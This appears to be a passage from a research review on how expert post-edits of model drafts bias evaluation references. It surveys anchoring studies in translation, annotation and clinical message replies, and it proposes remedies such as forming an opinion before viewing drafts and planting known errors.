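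With enough outside references, the advantage of a system's own post-edit disappears. In the study by Bentivogli and colleagues, comparing each sentence with the closest of six or seven other systems' post-edits gave the same average edit rate as using the system's own. Zouhar and Bojar found that agreement with human ratings improved up to about seven references. Few projects can afford to have an eye surgeon write seven rewrites of every answer. A cheaper design would give each question one draft, chosen at random from several models. Each of those models would have an advantage on an equal share of the questions, but models that wrote no drafts would still be at a disadvantage.

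Another option is to have one expert write from scratch and a second edit the result. WMT24++, a large set of translations from English, was made this way. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) describes its "post-edits" as revisions of human translations into 54 languages, with editors changing an average of 42.8% of segments. These references should carry little machine wording, provided the first translators followed the rules. In Zouhar and Bojar's data, editing human translations usually made them slightly better references, even when the editors were not professionals. However, this method takes a second person's time on every answer.

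An evaluator who already has rewrites could paraphrase them. Kloudová and colleagues note that paraphrasing would probably remove many of the wording choices that mark a text as a post-edit. They also cite *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), which reports that paraphrased references can make BLEU agree better with human judgments. If a model does the paraphrasing, it may add its own habitual wording, and someone has to check that it hasn't changed details such as "two weeks".

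Two inexpensive checks would show whether any of this is necessary. Kanojia and colleagues recommend scoring the unedited draft alongside the models' answers. If the draft beats answers that experts consider better, closeness to the draft is raising scores. The second check, which follows from the Czech case, is to have different experts answer a random sample of the questions from scratch, then score every model against both sets of references. If the model that wrote the drafts does much better than the other models against the rewrites, but loses that lead against the from-scratch answers, the rewrites are biased towards it.

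## Does seeing the draft change what experts judge to be right?

Paraphrasing an expert's rewrite can remove the wording of the model's draft but not its claims. If a surgeon who would have written "two weeks" approves a draft that gives "one week", judges who rely on her answer may mark "two weeks" as wrong. In experiments, people, including experts, tend to move towards a model's suggestion when they see it before forming their own view. Most of these experiments used labels or short decisions, but some evidence comes from whole answers.

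### Three ways a draft can change an answer

Suppose a patient asks when she can wash her hair after cataract surgery. The draft tells her to wait one week and adds that soapy water cannot hurt the eye. The surgeon who edits it could go wrong in three ways:

- She may keep an error that she would not have made herself, such as the claim about soapy water.
- She may fail to add something the draft omits, such as advice to tilt the head back over the basin.
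- She may adopt the draft's view on a matter of judgement, such as one week instead of two.

The eye surgeons who worked with Sharma and colleagues seem to have dealt best with plain errors. Besides the false answer about needles, one surgeon caught a draft that told patients not to eat for six hours before the operation. That rule suits general anaesthesia, but cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic and need to fast for only two hours. These are only the errors the surgeons noticed, and they may have missed others.

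Experts often let the draft stand on matters of judgement. The surgeon who left "one week" for hair washing did so because the advice was "not completely wrong". He said, "I edited only where there was strong disagreement." A few others admitted to skipping small corrections for local conditions when a draft seemed good enough. Another surgeon thought the drafts "can manipulate our thinking" and said, "It changes our mindset."

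These remarks describe different problems. The first surgeon still thought two weeks was right but chose not to say so. An evaluator could partly fix this by telling experts to change any advice they would not give themselves. That instruction won't help if the draft changes what the expert believes, because the expert will no longer see anything to change.

Omissions are harder to study because nobody records what an expert didn't think of. When the surgeons edited drafts directly, they added new content to only 14 answers, compared with 39 deletions and 27 substitutions. The drafts were long, so they may have needed more cutting. The interface may also matter. A manual count covering both direct editing and instructing the model found 43 additions and 63 deletions, which suggests that surgeons added more when the model fitted the new sentence in for them.

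*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, raises the more general concern that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. Still, checking a draft can work very well. Human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### What happens when experts see suggested labels

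Labelling experiments measure the effect more precisely, because researchers can count how often people choose the model's label with and without seeing it.

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to label each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India with any of 20 topics. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's suggested labels on the screen, and each interview went to one expert under each condition. Agreement with GPT-4 (Cohen's kappa, here multiplied by 100) averaged 43.9 without suggestions and 71.5 with them, and was higher with suggestions for all four experts and all four interviews. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96, excluding one expert who was delayed by interruptions.

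The experiment had only four experts, but the effect went in the same direction every time. It doesn't show whether the labels got worse, since an expert who sees a good suggestion should sometimes accept it.

In an earlier stage, the experts drew up the list of topics. Two worked unaided and agreed on 27. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 and ended up with 12, mostly by merging and removing suggestions rather than adding their own. All four then negotiated a final list of 20. It included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended although it covered only about 6% of the paragraphs. Drawing up topics is closer to writing an answer than choosing labels is, and the results suggest that a list that looks finished discourages people from looking for what is missing.

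*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers marked which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccination in New York. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

Without suggestions, the workers' majority choices included 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, the share was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, partly because the researchers added a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers.

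### A model that helps to write its own answer key

If people label data after seeing a model's suggestions, an evaluator who then tests the model against those labels will overestimate its performance. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of the model's labels that are correct according to the answer key. Recall (R) is the share of the key's labels that the model found. The score is

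F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and runs from 0 to 1. It is high only if both quantities are.

Suppose a model applies the label "basing decisions on data" to 20 excerpts. Unaided annotators apply it to 4, all among the model's 20, so the model's precision is 0.20, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.33. Other annotators see the model's labels first and apply the label to 19 excerpts, 16 of them among the model's 20. Measured against their labels, the same model output has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.82.

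These numbers are invented, but the real ones were similar. Unaided workers applied this label to 4 excerpts, and workers who saw suggestions applied it to 19. GPT-4's F1 score on the label rose from 0.36 to 0.81. Its average over all 20 labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and the largest increase on any label was 0.56. A social scientist using the assisted labels would have reached a different conclusion about the community, because a reason for getting vaccinated that was rare in the unaided labels was one of the most common in the assisted ones.

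The lower scores may not be the more accurate ones. Unaided crowdworkers often disagreed with one another on this task, so they may have missed themes that GPT-4 found. The experiment had no expert answer key to check which scores were right. But an evaluator can't judge how good a model is from its score if the model's own suggestions have shaped the answer key.

An older experiment did check the quality of the labels. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used five students who had trained for two months and then spent five months labelling grammar. For each word in a sentence, they marked which other word it depended on and how, for instance as its subject or object. For each of 360 sentences, one student labelled from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two more each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyses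 grammar. The table shows the percentage of words each parser got right when scored against each version of the labels.

| Labels used as the answer key | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, then reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected output of Turbo | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected output of RBG | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well against labels written from scratch, but each beat the other when the reference labels were corrected versions of its own output. Each also scored higher against corrected versions of the other's output than against the from-scratch labels, so editing one program's output brings people's labels somewhat closer to those of programs in general. Post-edited translations show the same pattern, but here it can't come from a choice between equally good wordings, because the guidelines define which label is correct.

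The fifth student then judged the disagreements without knowing where each label came from. Judges preferred the from-scratch label 57% to 64% of the time. The figure was 74% to 85% when a reviewer had approved a label that the other parser hadn't given. So reviewers often kept errors that someone working from scratch had avoided. The comparison somewhat favours the from-scratch labels, because two people had worked on each of those and only one on each corrected version. Still, the reviewers were experienced, and they had to mark every word as approved or changed, which was meant to stop them from approving labels without thinking.

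### Annotators who kept correcting

Annotators reject some of the suggestions they see. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to decide whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures, or were unrelated to them. Seven of the students received suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. They accepted 73% of the suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they did not become less critical as they got used to the model.

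The students also corrected clear mistakes. The model often took tweets containing a word like "measures" to be about government policy, including one about a Hamburg bar getting a working door lock. The students changed 99 such labels from "comment" to "unrelated". The model was right on 68% of tweets held back from training, so the students' acceptance rate of 72% doesn't suggest that they trusted it blindly.

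This is consistent with the other experiments, because annotators can correct many errors and still leave in more than they would have made themselves. The door lock, like the needle in the eye, was also an easy case, and an annotator who is unsure has less reason to overrule the model. However, Beck and colleagues cite three earlier studies of expert annotators that found no measurable bias, so the effect probably depends on the task and on how confident the annotators are.

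### Do the results apply to whole answers?

The effect could be weaker or stronger when experts edit answers than when annotators label text. It could be weaker because a subject expert often has a firm opinion before reading the draft, unlike a crowdworker who has just learned a list of 20 themes. It could be stronger because changing advice may mean rewriting several sentences, while changing a label takes one click, so an expert has more reason to let a tolerable claim stand. The expert also has no list of warnings the answer might have included, whereas an annotator can see every available label.

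Expertise reduces the influence of a wrong suggestion but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists were choosing a category, which is closer to labelling than to writing.

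The most direct evidence comes from *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024). Six cancer specialists at a Boston hospital replied to simulated patient messages, first by themselves and then by editing GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Each specialist answered 26 messages in both stages. Other doctors then recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained, such as education, self-care advice or an instruction to come in.

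Agreement between specialists on this content was close to chance when they wrote their own replies (a mean kappa of 0.10) and moderate when they edited drafts (0.52). The edited replies differed clearly in content from the specialists' own replies but not detectably from the drafts. Chen and colleagues conclude that doctors may adopt the model's assessment instead of using the model only to phrase their own.

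Length accounts for some of this. The specialists' own replies averaged 34 words and the edited ones 160, so the edited replies had room for education and self-care advice that a busy doctor would leave out. Two doctors who keep the same long draft will agree on much of its content even if neither has changed their mind.

But the drafts, though five times as long as the specialists' own replies, were less likely to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to say what the doctor would do next, and length can't explain those omissions. The specialists judged that 11 of the 156 drafts posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and one a risk of death, mostly because the draft misjudged how urgent the problem was. If the edited replies followed the drafts on whether to tell patients to come in, as they did overall, some patients who would otherwise have received an appointment would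 have stayed at home.

Doctors may be more critical of drafts when they are replying to real patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that in the primary care study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, doctors kept the pleasantries in the drafts but changed the substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. However, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues report that Dutch clinicians who used more than a tenth of a draft typically kept about 86% of it. Clinicians in daily practice can ignore a draft they dislike, so the drafts they keep are probably the ones they already agreed with. An evaluator who asks experts to edit every draft will also collect edits of drafts they would have ignored in practice.

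Writing with a model may also affect opinions outside medicine. Choi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with a language model that favoured one side of an issue, and their own views shifted too. That shift would be closer to the surgeon's "changed mindset" than to leaving a sentence alone to save effort.

### Learning or bias?

One objection is that an expert who follows a better-informed draft is learning, not making a mistake. The draft may mention a risk that a surgeon had forgotten, or reflect newer guidelines than the ones she learned. This objection has become stronger since most of these experiments, because model drafts are now better informed than many specialists on some questions.

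Higher agreement with the model fits both explanations, and so does higher accuracy if nearly all the suggestions are correct. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, students with suggestions labelled 91% of the check tweets correctly, compared with 71% for students without them. But 97% of the suggestions on those tweets were correct, because the model had trained on them. A student who accepted every suggestion without reading the tweets would have scored 97%.

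To tell whether a draft taught an expert something or biased them, an evaluator needs a mix of correct and incorrect drafts and a record of what the expert thought before seeing them. Yan (2026) collected both in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Trainee teachers read short classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

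Half of the advice was right, according to a panel of experts, and half was misleading. Trainees who answered before seeing the advice changed a wrong answer to a right one in 19.5% of cases when the advice was right, and a right answer to a wrong one in 10.3% of cases when it was misleading. Whether advice helps more than it harms in practice depends on how often it is wrong.

Even an expert who changes a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the draft may just be copying it. She has learned something only if she can explain the correction or get a similar question right later without a draft. An evaluator who just wants a correct reference answer may not care about the difference, but it matters if the same expert will later judge other answers.

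This approach requires a right answer, but surgeons differ on how long to wait before washing the hair. For such questions, the evaluator could randomly assign surgeons to one of two drafts that are identical except that one says one week and the other says two. Suppose the edited answers average 1.2 weeks in the first group and 1.8 in the second. The drafts differed by one week and the answers by 0.6, so 60% of the difference between the drafts remained after editing. If the surgeons' advice simply follows whichever number they saw, neither group can have learned the truth from its draft.

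Some of the draft's influence on experts may still be useful. One surgeon in the cataract study said that colleagues tell patients to return at different times after surgery, while the hospital would want them all to say "one week". A draft that reflects hospital policy makes the answers more consistent, which helps if the reference is meant to state that policy. But this consistency is misleading if the reference is meant to show what specialists think independently, because ten surgeons who approved the same draft have not given ten independent opinions.

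### Forming an opinion before seeing the draft

The best-tested remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the advice. In Yan's experiment, one group did this and another saw the advice from the start. The table shows the percentage of final answers in which both the plan and the reason were right.

| | Answered first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
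| Misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |

Trainees who answered first copied the misleading advice completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% in the other group. When the advice was correct, the groups did not differ significantly, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss from answering first. Taken at face value, the percentages imply that answering first gives better results overall once more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. That threshold is very uncertain because it depends on the one-percentage-point difference between the groups when the advice was correct, and because people might check less carefully if errors were that rare.

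Other experiments had similar results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong assessments from the system made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment before giving their own. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals, in which deciding before seeing the advice reduced the influence of wrong advice but did not remove it.

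Experts could commit to a view of a whole answer by writing a short note before they open the draft, since writing the full answer from scratch would defeat the purpose of a draft. The surgeon, for example, could write "two weeks, tilt head back, no soap in eye" and then compare the note with the draft. The comparison would reveal both the missing advice about the basin and the disagreement about timing. A note may not be enough by itself, though. The cancer specialists had replied to the messages before they edited the drafts, and their edited replies still resembled the drafts in content.

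In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz describes the trade-off behind this remedy. Experts who check a model's proposals tend to approve them, but experts who work unaided get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go. Dietz's prototype therefore lets experts decide what matters and leaves the phrasing to the model, which may not propose points of its own. In one example, an expert reading about avocado farming notes "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". The model turns the note into a precise question and finds which systems' answers address it.

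This protects experts' judgement about what to include better than editing does, but not completely. The experts get their ideas by reading the systems' answers, so they could also miss a point that every system misses. Dietz suggests hiding the systems' names and showing the answers in random order, which would prevent favouritism but not this problem. The paper presents the design but doesn't test whether it improves experts' judgements.

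### Other remedies

Having one person criticise the draft and another edit it, as NVIDIA did, should help with advice that is "not completely wrong", because the critic can object without fixing anything. But the critic still reads the draft first, so this does little to stop the draft from changing the critic's opinion. Adding a note written before the draft is read would address both problems.

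Evaluators can also plant known errors in some of the drafts and count how many the experts correct. If a surgeon corrects 16 of 20, she perhaps misses a fifth of similar real errors. But with only 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. The planted errors should include missing warnings as well as false statements, because a surgeon who catches every false statement may still overlook omissions. Before the answers are used, someone must remove any planted errors the experts missed.

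Finding errors may also make experts more careful. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians checked 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who had seen errors before checked more thoroughly, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. These are associations, so it may be that careful people find more errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning can also make people adopt less of an AI system's bias. The warning probably has to mention errors. When Schroeder and colleagues told workers only that the suggestions came from AI, the workers still adopted more than 80% of them.

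Berzak and colleagues propose that annotators review draft labels where several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch, because judges had found little wrong with approved labels that both parsers shared. An evaluator could similarly get drafts from two unrelated models and ask for an answer written from scratch wherever their advice differs. This would catch a disagreement between one week and two weeks, but not an error that both models make or a warning that both omit.

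None of these methods shows whether the experts' judgement has shifted across a whole dataset. To test that, the evaluator can reuse the from-scratch answers collected to check whether rewrites favour one model's wording, this time comparing the advice. Someone who doesn't know how each answer was made should list its recommendations, such as how long to wait and when to call the clinic. If the rewrites agree with the drafts' recommendations much more often than the from-scratch answers do, the drafts have influenced the experts. A specialist who has seen none of the drafts can then decide which recommendations are better. As with wording, the evaluator needs at least two from-scratch answers per question to measure how much specialists normally differ.
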